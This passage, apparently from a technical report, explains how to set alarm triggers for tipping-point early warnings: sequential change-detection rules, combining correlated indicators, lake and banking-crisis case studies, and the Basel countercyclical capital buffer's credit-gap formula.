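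If ρ is constant, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm. An alarm set at 95 percent is false at most 5 percent of the time. That threshold is far too strict when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. Shiryaev's original formulation multiplies the average delay by a penalty per reading and adds the probability of a false alarm, so a higher penalty lowers the trigger value.

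The Shiryaev-Roberts rule avoids having to estimate ρ. Dividing the odds by ρ and letting ρ shrink to zero gives

R(new) = (1 + R(old)) × likelihood ratio,

with an alarm when R passes a set height. R adds up the evidence for every possible starting date, whereas the cumulative sum uses only the starting date that fits best. When false alarms are rare, the Shiryaev-Roberts rule is also close to optimal for worst-case delay.

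Halme and Koivunen compared how quickly the rules detected a shift of half a standard deviation, with one false alarm per 1,000 readings. The cumulative sum had the smallest worst-case delay, but the Shiryaev-Roberts and Shiryaev rules were faster when the change came after a long period of monitoring. A designer who expects to watch a safe system for decades therefore has some reason to prefer those two rules.

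### Delay against false alarms

Any of these rules becomes slower if the designer demands fewer false alarms. Let N be the average number of readings between false alarms, and let I be the information per reading, meaning the average log likelihood ratio after the change. To a first approximation,

expected delay = ln(N)/I.

For a bell curve that shifts by d standard deviations, I = d²/2. With d = 1, one false alarm per 100 readings costs about 9 readings of delay, and one per 1,000 costs about 14. The table compares this estimate with more accurate figures for two rules:

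| Average readings between false alarms | Delay, single-reading rule | Delay, cumulative sum | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 10 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 305 | 15 | 18 |

The cumulative-sum column includes David Siegmund's correction for the sum jumping past the alarm height instead of landing on it. The corrected values agree closely with standard quality-control tables, which give a delay of 10.4 at one false alarm per 930 readings.

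The first-order estimate is therefore three or four readings too long here, but it is right about the cost of extra caution. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds between four and five readings of delay. Halme and Koivunen's simulations also matched the predicted slope. A closer approximation for bell-curve readings is

expected delay = (ln(N × I) − 1)/I.

The two formulas differ more for weak signals. For a shift of half a standard deviation and one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the first gives a delay of 55 readings and the second gives 31. Doubling the shift would cut even the 31-reading delay to a third, so a better indicator saves far more time than a lower alarm height.

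### When there is a point of no return

Quality-control engineers usually judge an alarm rule by its average delay, because a faulty machine spoils more goods every hour. With a tipping point, a delay may do no harm while people still have time to decide and act, but may be ruinous after that. The designer should therefore maximize the chance that the alarm comes after the indicator first changes and while there is still time to decide and act.

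For a shift of one standard deviation, the approximate chances are:

| Readings available | One false alarm per 1,000 readings: single-reading rule | One per 1,000: cumulative sum | One per 100: single-reading rule | One per 100: cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | 70% | 69% | 93% |
| 24 | 36% | 97% | 90% | over 99% |

If an alarm must sound within 12 readings, a rule with an average delay of 10 readings will be too late in about 30 percent of cases. Allowing ten times as many false alarms reduces that to 7 percent. With monthly readings, this adds about one false alarm per decade. If a late alarm is 50 times as bad as a false one, the change is worthwhile when real approaches to a tipping point occur more often than about once a century.

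Adding up evidence loses its advantage when the window is very short. If only one reading arrives in time, the single-reading rule is the best choice.

Halme and Koivunen describe two modifications of the cumulative sum for situations where delay is harmful. H. Vincent Poor found that when the penalty for delay grows exponentially, the best rule adds a constant to the sum at every step. Alexander Tartakovsky and colleagues used a very similar statistic for changes that are visible only for a limited time and derived the rule with the highest chance of detecting them in that time.

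### Gradual drift and correlated readings

The formulas above assume a sudden shift, but critical slowing down usually develops gradually. If the mean rises by c standard deviations per reading, the evidence accumulated after n readings is roughly c²n³/6, even for a designer who knows c in advance. Setting this equal to ln(N) gives the first-order delay. With c = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the delay is 25 readings. Halving c lengthens it by 60 percent, to 40 readings, but also doubles the time until the mean reaches any given level.

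Correlation between readings is a bigger problem. Suppose a designer sets the cumulative sum to give one false alarm per 1,000 readings, assuming the readings are independent, but they have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5. High readings then come in runs, and the variance of the running sum is about three times what the designer expected. False alarms come every few dozen readings instead of every 1,000.

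The designer can remove the correlation by predicting each reading from the one before and using only the prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm rate but cuts the information per reading to a third, so the first-order delay rises from 14 readings to 41. Indicators of slowing down are especially prone to correlated readings because their moving windows overlap.

In practice, designers set the alarm height by simulation. Halme and Koivunen used 5,000 simulated runs to find heights even for independent bell-curve readings. For a real indicator, the designer can proceed as follows:

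1. Fit a model of the safe system that reproduces its seasons, its correlations and the size of its random shocks.
2. Generate thousands of long safe records and calculate the indicator with the same window and trend correction that the working alarm will use.
3. Adjust the height until false alarms are as rare as required.
4. Simulate approaches to the tipping point at several speeds and count how often the alarm sounds in time.

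With 1,000 simulated approaches to the tipping point, an estimated hit rate of 90 percent has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Errors in the model are likely to matter more than this sampling error, so the designer should repeat the simulations with stronger correlation and larger shocks.

### Experiments on whole lakes

*A new approach for rapid detection of nearby thresholds* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2014) adapted these sequential methods to ecosystems. Researchers later used the method in lakes they had deliberately fertilized to cause algal blooms. They calculated standard deviation and autocorrelation over 28-day windows, and the alarm sounded when enough evidence had accumulated that the fertilized lake had diverged from a nearby unfertilized one. Comparing the lakes keeps a hot summer that affects both from causing a false alarm.

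In one of these experiments, the alarm triggered an action. *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) reports that the team began fertilizing Peter Lake in Michigan on June 1, 2015, and stopped on June 29 because autocorrelation had risen. According to the University of Virginia (2017), the warnings in these experiments came more than two weeks before the bloom, and stopping the nutrients reversed the bloom. Michael Pace, who led the study, said it would be better to cut nutrients from the start. The researchers could stop adding nutrients in a day, which is impossible where the nutrients come from farms and sewage works.

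A single success does not show how often the alarm is right. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* pooled lake records with and without added nutrients. Alarms based on standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was heading for a bloom as when it was not. If the odds of an approaching bloom are 1 to 49 before such an alarm, they rise to between 1 to 20 and 1 to 6 after it. Alarms based on autocorrelation were never more frequent before blooms than in safe periods, for any of the variables measured. Autocorrelation had prompted the team to stop fertilizing Peter Lake, so that success may have been partly luck.

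*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers changed a lake's food web by adding top predators over three years. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the shift was complete, but the food web was already reorganizing by then. How useful a warning is at that stage depends on whether removing the predators would still have restored the old food web.

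Outside experiments, the evidence is worse. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) examined plankton records from lakes around the world and found few critical transitions, and most indicators did no better than chance.

### TIPMOC

An alarm can also be based on the shape of the curve that variance follows before tipping. Near the most common kind of tipping point, variance is inversely proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) uses this curve in a method called TIPMOC.

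TIPMOC computes the variance of 100 samples at each of a series of rising stress levels. From the eighth level on, it fits a straight line and a curve that goes to infinity at some future stress level. It scores each fit with a standard measure that rewards accuracy and penalizes extra parameters. If the curve scores better by at least 10 points at three levels in a row, TIPMOC raises an alarm and estimates the tipping point as the level where the curve goes to infinity.

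Masuda ran 100 simulations of each of several systems. TIPMOC detected between 93 and 100 percent of the approaching transitions and gave no false alarms in two systems that never tipped. These rates apply to whole monitoring runs, so they already account for repeated testing. Seeing no false alarms in 100 runs is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3 percent.

But the false-alarm test was fairly easy. In one of the two safe systems, the variance rose along a straight line, as the competing model assumes. Masuda did not test random shocks that grow faster and faster, which could produce a similar curve without any tipping point. He also did not apply the method to real data, because there is still little experimental evidence that variance rises this way near tipping points.

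The timing estimates were much less reliable than the alarms. In the systems with uncorrelated shocks, between 21 and 91 percent of the estimates fell within a tolerance band around the true tipping point. In one system, correlated shocks combined with unevenly spaced stress levels cut this share from 70 to 32 percent, while detection stayed at 99 percent. When alarms came earlier, the estimated tipping point also tended to be too early. A designer could use TIPMOC to start action but should not base a deadline on its estimated tipping point.

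The alarm's lead time may also be short. In Masuda's main example, the stress rose from 0 to a tipping point at 3.08, and the alarm sounded at 2.70, with 12 percent of the distance left. If that rise took 50 years at a steady pace, people would have about six years to respond.

### How speed shortens the warning

Lead time also depends on how fast the stress rises. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, measured this effect in a one-meter air duct containing an electrically heated wire mesh. Above a certain heating power, feedback between the heat and the sound waves makes the air oscillate violently, a problem that can destroy rocket engines. They raised the voltage at different constant rates and recorded the time between the alarm and the start of the oscillations.

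With an alarm set at an autocorrelation of 0.4, the warning time was proportional to the speed raised to the power −0.76. Doubling the speed therefore cut the warning time by about 41 percent, and a tenfold increase cut it by 83 percent. For the Hurst exponent, which measures how persistent the fluctuations are, the power was −0.84. Variance gave almost no warning at any speed, because it rose only when the oscillations began.

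In faster runs, the alarm came further from the transition in heating power, but the heating covered that distance sooner. A designer who looks only at the heating power at the alarm could therefore wrongly conclude that faster change is safer. Pavithran and Sujith also measured warning time up to the start of the oscillations. In fast runs, the oscillations began well after the heating had passed the tipping point, so part of the measured warning time came from that delay.

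Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, tested how far ahead an alarm can work. They fixed a time horizon and asked whether the system would tip within it. Under steadily rising stress, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly to zero at the tipping point, so they fitted a line to recent estimates and extended it to the end of the horizon. The alarm sounded if the projected value was below a trigger. They drew ROC curves from 100 simulated runs that tipped within the horizon and 100 that did not.

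The alarm worked well close to the tipping point and over short horizons. Its performance fell quickly for longer horizons and earlier predictions, even with steadily rising stress and a simple system. It did worse when the stress could rise toward the tipping point and then retreat, because extrapolating a straight line cannot predict the reversal. More precise estimates of the recovery rate would not solve this problem.

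The worst results came from what Ashwin and colleagues call an accelerating cascade, in which a slow system drives a faster one. For example, a collapsing Greenland ice sheet could release enough fresh water to tip the Atlantic overturning circulation. If the ice sheet affects the ocean most while it is collapsing, the stress on the ocean stays low for a long time and then rises abruptly. In simulations of such cascades, alarms based on the faster system did no better than chance until the slower one had begun to tip. The slower system could still give warning of its own tipping, so a designer who knows about such a link should base the trigger on the slower system.

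### Waiting for confirmation

Agencies often guard against false alarms by waiting for a second or third high reading. TIPMOC's requirement of three in a row is an example. Waiting protects against isolated errors, such as those from a faulty sensor, but it can add a long delay.

Suppose the agency with the 5 percent monthly rule keeps its trigger value of 1.64 and requires three high readings in a row. False alarms then occur about once every 8,400 months, but the average wait for an alarm after a shift of one standard deviation is 76 months. A cumulative sum with equally rare false alarms takes about 15 months. Lowering the trigger value to 1.26 raises the false alarm rate to one per 1,000 months and cuts the wait to 25 months. At that rate, a single-reading rule takes 55 months and a cumulative sum takes 10.

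These figures assume independent readings. If each value comes from a 28-day moving window, three consecutive daily values share 26 days of data, so the second and third add little evidence. Confirming the first requires fresh data or a different instrument.

Whether to wait at all depends on what the next reading could change. Suppose the probability of an approaching transition is already high enough to justify action. The agency can act now, or it can wait for one more test with hit rate H and false-alarm rate A and act only if the test is positive. Let g be the chance that the point of no return passes during the wait if a transition is approaching. With F and M as the costs of a false alarm and a miss, waiting is better if

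(1 − p)(1 − A)F > pM(1 − H(1 − g)).

The left side is the expected saving from avoiding unnecessary action, and the right side is the expected loss from a negative test or a missed deadline. With p = 10 percent, F = 1 and M = 50, a test with a 95 percent hit rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate makes waiting worthwhile as long as g is below about 13 percent. If the hit rate is 69 percent and the false-alarm rate is 16 percent, waiting is never worthwhile, even with no risk of missing the deadline.

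Informative data also tend to arrive late. Singh, Quinn and colleagues (2018), in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, simulated a lake with steadily worsening phosphorus pollution and a point of no return in year 45. They used four statistical methods to update the estimated probability of collapse every year, starting from slightly over 50 percent. One method's estimate fell for the first two decades before rising. The estimates improved most as the lake began to tip, and on average across ten simulated data sets, none reached 100 percent before year 45.

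A planner who waited for certainty would have lost that lake. Even if a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, the expected-cost rule would require action at any probability above 33 percent, so the planner should have cut pollution in the first year. Singh and colleagues note that controlled increases in pollution could reveal more about where the threshold is. That would be reasonable in a small experimental lake where people can stop the inflow at once, but dangerous in a system that cannot be restored.

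## Combining several indicators in one trigger

Waiting for another reading uses up time before the point of no return. A second indicator can add evidence at once, as long as it does not share the errors of the first. The designer then has to decide how several readings become one alarm. These are the main options:

| Rule | When the alarm sounds | Data needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | At least one indicator passes its trigger value | Safe records for each indicator | False alarms add up |
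| At least k of n | A set number of indicators pass their trigger values | Safe records of all the indicators together | Shared errors produce several votes at once, and an extreme reading counts no more than a marginal one |
| Weighted sum | The readings, put on a common scale, weighted and added, pass a trigger value | The mean and spread of each indicator in safe periods | Several calm readings can cancel an alarming one |
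| Probability model (logit) | An estimated probability passes a trigger value | Many past transitions and safe periods | With few transitions, the weights reflect chance |
| Decision tree | A series of yes-or-no questions leads to a branch marked dangerous | Still more transitions, because each branch needs its own | Some branches rest on a handful of cases |
| Multiplied likelihood ratios | The resulting odds pass a trigger value | The distribution of each indicator before transitions and in safe periods | Correlated indicators make the same evidence count twice |

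A logit model estimates the probability p of a transition from the readings x₁, x₂ and so on:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Multiplying likelihood ratios also means adding terms on the log-odds scale. But a logit model fits all the weights together, so it can allow for overlap between indicators if there are enough past cases to show it.

### Counting votes

Suppose five independent indicators each have a 10 percent false-alarm rate and a 60 percent hit rate. The chance that at least one sounds in a safe period is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and before a transition it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent. The chance that at least three sound in a safe period is

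10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9 percent,

and the same sum with 0.6 and 0.4 gives a hit rate of 68 percent. The last two columns of this table show what happens if the readings follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5:

| Indicators required | False alarms, independent | Hits, independent | False alarms, correlated | Hits, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99% | 29% | 90% |
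| 2 of 5 | 8% | 91% | 13% | 77% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 68% | 5.5% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 34% | 2% | 45% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 8% | 0.6% | 25% |

A majority vote is often too strict. Suppose the base rate is 5 percent, and count a false alarm as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 50. With five independent indicators, the best rule is to act when at least two give a warning, which has an expected loss of 0.29. Requiring three raises the loss to 0.80. Using only one of these indicators gives a loss of 1.10, which is worse than always acting (0.95).

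Correlation between the indicators changes which rule is best. In the correlated case, requiring two of the five indicators gives a loss of 0.69, while requiring any one gives 0.53. A designer who assumed independence would choose the wrong rule and expect less than half the true loss.

Multiplying likelihood ratios can produce much larger errors. Each alarm here has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6, and each silence has one of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. Three alarms and two silences multiply to 43, which raises a probability of 5 percent to 69 percent. If the three alarms come from copies of one indicator, the evidence is equivalent to one alarm and two silences, and the probability rises to only 6 percent.

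### What correlation costs

Take two equally good indicators whose readings are on average one standard deviation higher before a transition than in safe periods. Their sum is 2 units higher, and its variance is 2(1 + r), where r is the correlation between them. The sum therefore separates the two cases by

2/√(2(1 + r)) = √(2/(1 + r))

standard deviations. That is 1.41 when r = 0 and 1.05 when r = 0.8. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, one indicator catches 39 percent of transitions, two independent ones catch 55 percent, and two with a correlation of 0.8 catch 41 percent.

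For n such indicators with pairwise correlation r, the separation is √(n/(1 + (n − 1)r)), which never exceeds 1/√r. When r is 0.5, the limit is 1.41, so a hundred indicators give no more separation than two independent ones.

The designer should measure the correlation r within safe periods and, where possible, within periods before transitions. Over a whole record, two good indicators will be correlated simply because both rise before a transition, and this correlation does not make the trigger worse.

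An indicator that does not respond to the approaching transition can still help if it shares noise with one that does. Suppose the second indicator has no separation, but its noise has a correlation of 0.8 with the first's. Subtracting the second reading from the first removes much of the noise and raises the separation from 1 to 1.58, whereas adding the two would cut it to 0.53. The unfertilized lake that researchers compared with Peter Lake served as this kind of second indicator.

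### Variance and autocorrelation from one record

In the simple model, variance and autocorrelation both respond to the same recovery rate, because variance is s²/(1 − a²), where s² is the variance of the shocks and a is the lag-1 autocorrelation. Yet designers often treat a rise in each as an independent sign of slowing down.

Their sampling errors also overlap. In a long record, the estimates of a and s² have independent errors, but any error in a carries over into the variance. Working this through gives a correlation between the errors of the two indicators of

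√(2a²/(1 + a²)).

The correlation between the two indicators is 0.63 when a is 0.5 and 0.88 when a is 0.8. The second indicator therefore adds least when the system is already slow to recover. A single chance excursion can also raise both indicators, as in the collapses that Boettiger and Hastings simulated.

Some composites repeat the same statistic more directly. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* (Clements and Ozgul, 2016) used five indicators calculated from population counts. Three were the lag-1 autocorrelation, the coefficient linking each reading to the one before, and its inverse. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) shows that the first two are equal in a system near equilibrium under small disturbances. A voting rule that included all three would count one quantity three times.

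Variance and autocorrelation can also fail together. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), if a system has several interacting parts, measurements dominated by the stable parts can hide the rise in both. So if neither rises, that is only weak evidence of safety. An independent indicator usually has to come from a different measurement, such as body size in addition to population size when monitoring animals.

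### Banking crises in the European Union

The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, compared several ways of combining indicators in 2014. In *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer*, its experts tried to signal banking crises between one and five years ahead. They listed 33 crises and near-crises since 1970, but only 25 had usable data. Their main results were these:

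| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single indicator: bank credit gap | 0.81 | 90% | 41% |
| Best pair: household credit gap and growth in commercial property prices | 0.89 | 83% | 19% |
| Logit with four variables, 1,198 quarters of data | 0.84 | 87% | 33% |
| Logit with four variables, 380 quarters from 12 countries | 0.90 | 84% | 19% |
| Decision trees | above 0.9 | 87% | 9% |

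Of the two versions of the credit gap, one counts only lending by banks and the other counts only lending to households. A pair signalled a crisis only when both indicators passed their trigger values. In the last row, the area is for a combination of 1,000 trees, while the two rates are for a single tree.

Combining indicators mainly reduced false alarms. Of the 20 best pairs, 15 had a lower false-alarm rate than their better member alone, and 12 had a higher hit rate. In the top five pairs, the correlation between the two indicators was only 0.02 to 0.19. Pairing a credit gap with a measure of repayment burden, such as household debt payments, adds more information than pairing it with a second credit gap, which mostly repeats the first.

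But much of the apparent gain came from comparing different periods. Data on commercial property prices mostly begin in the late 1990s. When the experts limited the household credit gap to the same shorter period, its area under the curve rose to 0.88, leaving the best pair with almost no advantage. The logit results also depend on the sample. In the larger sample, using four variables instead of the bank credit gap alone raised the area under the curve only from 0.82 to 0.84. In the smaller sample, it rose from 0.77 to 0.90, but that sample covered an average of six years per country and mostly reflects the global financial crisis.

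All the results also come from the data used to fit the models. The experts tried almost 500 pairs and about 32,700 logit models, so some would have looked good by chance. They thought there were too few crises for a strict test on unseen cases. Some of the fitted rules make little sense. The second-best pair could give a warning when commercial property prices were falling and house prices were lower than usual relative to income. In the logit models, faster growth in total credit lowered the estimated risk on average, the opposite of what the experts expected.

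The decision tree deserves the most caution, even though it looks best. One branch of the study's example tree gives a 100 percent probability of crisis from four quarters of data, which could all come from the run-up to one crisis. Counting the quarters in all the tree's branches gives a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 29 percent, so the published rates of 87 and 9 percent seem to describe a different tree. The study supports looking at property prices and debt payments alongside credit, but it does not establish which method of combining them would work best in the next crisis.

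### Composite indicators in ecology and epidemics

Clements and Ozgul tested composite indicators on replicated populations of a single-celled predator, which they raised in small tubes while reducing its food supply at three speeds. They standardized each indicator by subtracting its long-run mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then added the results with equal weights. Seven indicators, two of them based on body size, gave 127 possible combinations.

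Setting the trigger value two standard deviations above the running mean gave a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent and hit rates of up to 65 percent. At one standard deviation, warnings came up to 16 days ahead, but more than half of the safe cases also triggered a warning. The most robust composite used the variability of the counts, the mean body size and the spread of body sizes. Body size was included in 85 percent of the most reliable composites at the higher trigger value.

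This supports adding a different kind of measurement. The exact rates are less certain, because Clements and Ozgul picked the best of 127 composites using the same 37 populations, and only 11 of those populations had a steady food supply.

Results from real lakes are weaker. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* compared single indicators with methods that pool several kinds of plankton in nine lakes. On monthly data, the pooled methods were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the best single-series method. On yearly data, the figures were 71 and 67 percent. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Part of the reason may be that plankton in one lake share the same weather and water.

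Counting a success whenever any one of several indicators rises makes them look more reliable than they are. Chevalier and Grenouillet (2018), in *Global assessment of early warning signs that temperature could undergo regime shifts*, cite a study in which at least one of four indicators detected 14 of 16 known transitions, but they warn that this approach raises the false-alarm rate. If the four indicators were independent and each had a 10 percent false-alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm in about 34 percent of records with no transition.

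For diseases, good simulations can partly replace data from past outbreaks. Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, fitted a logit model with eight indicators to simulated epidemics, then applied it to real case counts without refitting. The model gave about four years of warning before the mumps outbreak in England in 2004–05. For whooping cough in the United States, almost all the states with a resurgence were above the trigger value from 1990, but so were 30 to 50 percent of the states without one. Cases had been rising nationally since the late 1970s, so many of the correct detections probably came after the resurgence had begun.

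The composite performed better than any of its indicators alone. Kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) and the coefficient of variation performed worst individually, but they were among the three most heavily weighted indicators. Both had negative weights, so the model subtracted them, much as one would subtract readings from a control lake. Dropping indicators because they perform badly alone can therefore discard useful information.

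### Machine learning on unseen systems

Neural networks can combine many features of a record without anyone choosing the features. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, trained a network called TipPFN on about a million simulated tasks and tested it on new records, mostly from kinds of system not in the training data. TipPFN can also use example records from the same system to help interpret a new one.

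With two examples, the network's average area under the ROC curve was 0.86, compared with 0.57 for variance and 0.61 for an earlier neural network. With no examples it was 0.68, which is more relevant to a designer who has no past transitions to supply. In two simulated systems that tipped because conditions changed too fast, the score without examples was about 0.3 or lower, so the network tended to rate safe records as more dangerous than those that led to tipping.

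On measured data, TipPFN with two examples scored 0.82 for epileptic seizures and 0.83 for water fleas, but only 0.52 for a noisy laboratory experiment. With one example, it scored 0.36 for the seizures, worse than with no examples. The averages also somewhat favor TipPFN, because Sevinchan and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best results across these same systems.

Another network, EWSNet, did badly in the nine-lake study. One version detected 92 percent of transitions in monthly data but also gave false alarms in 80 percent of safe cases, a likelihood ratio of only 1.15. A version trained on rescaled data did even worse, detecting only 12 percent of transitions and giving false alarms in 23 percent of safe cases. Such a network could serve as one indicator among several, but the designer should first measure its error rates on the system it will monitor.

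### Why few transitions favor equal weights

Fitted weights are better than equal ones only if there is enough data to estimate them. Suppose five independent indicators separate dangerous from safe periods by 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 standard deviations. The ideal weights are proportional to those numbers and give a combined separation of 1.21. Equal weights give 1.12, even though the best indicator's separation is four times the worst's.

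With only five past transitions, each estimated separation has a standard error of about 0.45, even if the designer has unlimited safe records. Weights based on those estimates give a combined separation of about 1.0, which is lower than equal weights give. The estimated weights do better than equal weights only after roughly 15 transitions, or more if the designer also has to estimate the correlations.

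The larger logit test in the European study had 314 pre-crisis quarters, but these came from at most 25 crises. Of the 33 crises on the full list, 14 were part of the global financial crisis and so had a common cause.

With equal weights, the designer should still use the mechanism of the transition to decide whether a rise or a fall in each indicator counts as a warning. Closely related indicators should go into one group, and each group should get the same total weight. In a lake, the variance and autocorrelation of algae would share one weight, while plant cover and the fish stock would each get a weight of the same size. A control should be in the same group as the indicator it corrects and be subtracted from that indicator. Designers with a well-tested model of the system can instead fit the weights to simulated transitions, as Brett and Rohani did.

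### Missing data and disagreement

A trigger should not treat a missing reading as a calm one. When multiplying likelihood ratios, the designer can give the missing reading a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. A voting rule needs a separate alarm threshold for each number of working indicators. If one of the five independent indicators fails and the rule still requires three alarms, the hit rate falls from 68 to 48 percent. Requiring two alarms from the remaining four indicators gives a hit rate of 82 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

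Missing data is sometimes a warning, as when a flood destroys a gauge or a bank stops reporting its losses. The designer should therefore set a maximum time without data, after which someone must inspect the system or treat the missing indicator as a warning.

Disagreement between indicators can show what kind of change is happening. Chevalier and Grenouillet found rising autocorrelation but no trend in variability in the temperatures of Greenland and northeastern Canada, and the reverse near the equator in Africa. Higher variance without higher autocorrelation may mean only that the shocks have become larger. Higher autocorrelation without higher variance can occur if the system responds slowly compared with the shocks. But *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) shows that with two interacting species, variance should rise near the transition, while the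 autocorrelation of each species may be a poor guide.

The trigger should therefore not require every indicator to show a warning. For each likely pattern of disagreement, the designer should write down in advance which explanation to check, how long the check may take and what to do if it is inconclusive. By default, the alarm should depend on the combined odds, with a likelihood ratio of 1 for any indicator that cannot detect the kind of transition in question.

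### Slow, fast and decisive indicators

A trigger should not require simultaneous warnings from indicators that change at different times. In the European study, credit growth signalled crises years ahead, while debt payments became informative only about six quarters before. House prices often rose until two or three years before a crisis and then fell, so a rule requiring high house prices and high debt payments in the same quarter could miss a crisis that both had signalled at different times.

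An alarm from a slow indicator can stay in force for a fixed period and lower the trigger value for faster indicators during that time. Suppose an expensive measure is worthwhile only if the probability of a transition is above one third. If the base rate is 5 percent, a fast indicator needs a likelihood ratio above 9.5 to justify the measure. If a slow indicator has already raised the probability to 20 percent, a ratio above 2 is enough. If the fast indicator would give its alarm too late for the measure to work, the slow indicator must be able to trigger the measure alone.

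*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) followed students who stopped practicing and combined several indicators to classify each student's state as stable, vulnerable, warning, critical or failing. It ignored isolated warnings, which reduces noise but can miss a student who shows only one warning before stopping.

A designer can allow for this by naming certain readings that set off the alarm whatever the other indicators show. In the five-indicator example, each silent indicator multiplies the odds of a transition by about 0.44, so four multiply them by 0.039. With a base rate of 5 percent and a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a reading from the fifth indicator needs a likelihood ratio of at least 9.7 to justify action alone. An extreme reading that occurs before 20 percent of transitions and in 1 percent of safe periods has a ratio of 20, so it qualifies even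 though it misses most transitions. Adding it to a two-of-five rule raises the false-alarm rate by at most one percentage point.

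## The bank capital buffer as a trigger in use

Regulators have documented the countercyclical capital buffer in unusual detail, from the choice of indicator to the buffer's first emergency. The buffer makes banks hold more capital during a lending boom so that they can keep lending when the boom ends. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mainly shareholders' money. The rules come from *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation. The committee did not design the buffer to prevent crises. It hoped higher capital requirements might also slow the boom, but called this a side benefit.

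### From the credit gap to a capital requirement

The committee compared several kinds of indicator. GDP moves up and down faster than the long lending cycles that end in crises. Property and share prices rose before crises but fell back toward their trends well before the trouble started, so regulators relying on them would have released the buffer too early. Bank profits were a warning sign in Britain and the United States before 2007, but rarely elsewhere. Loan losses are low in any good period, so regulators cannot use them to distinguish a mild boom from a dangerous one.

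The ratio of private credit to GDP did best, because it tended to rise smoothly and far above its trend before the most serious crises. The credit gap is this ratio minus its trend. Dividing by GDP adjusts for the size of the economy, and subtracting the trend allows for the gradual growth of lending as a country develops. Credit includes bonds and loans from abroad as well as bank loans, since a company that defaults on a foreign lender will probably default on its bank too.

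The trend comes from a standard tool called the Hodrick-Prescott filter. If y is the credit ratio in each quarter, the filter picks the trend g that minimizes

Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]².

The first sum penalizes distance from the data and the second penalizes changes in slope, so a large λ gives a nearly straight trend. Economists use a λ of 1,600 for business cycles in quarterly data. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis explain in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* why the value used here is much larger. Credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles, and λ should grow with the fourth power of that ratio. This gives 1,600 × 4⁴, or 409,600, which the committee rounded to 400,000. Regulators rerun the filter every quarter, using only the data up to that quarter.

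The guide then converts the gap into a capital requirement, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, with riskier loans counting for more). It is zero for gaps up to 2 points and 2.5 percent for gaps of 10 points or more. In between,

guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8,

so a gap of 6 points gives 1.25 percent. The committee's figures for the United Kingdom, where it dates the crisis to the third quarter of 2007, show the calculation at work:

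| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q1 | 121.4 | 121.1 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005 Q3 | 130.5 | 126.1 | 4.4 | 0.75% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

### Why 2 and 10 points

The committee wanted the lower value to be low enough that the gap would pass it at least two to three years before a crisis, because banks get a year to raise the capital. It also had to be high enough to require nothing in normal times. The upper value had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before major crises, such as those in Japan in the 1990s and the United States in 2007. The committee settled on 2 and 10 after examining 24 past crises:

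| Type of crisis | Crises | Average gap above 2 in the second year before | Average gap above 10 in the last year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Other domestic | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Caused by exposure to other countries | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Japan's was the only very severe crisis without a large gap in its last year, and the committee had named it as a reason for choosing 10. Japan's gap averaged about 12 points three years before the crisis but only 2.5 points in the final year, when the guide would have been close to zero. Regulators who followed the formula strictly would have let Japanese banks run down nearly the whole buffer just before they needed it.

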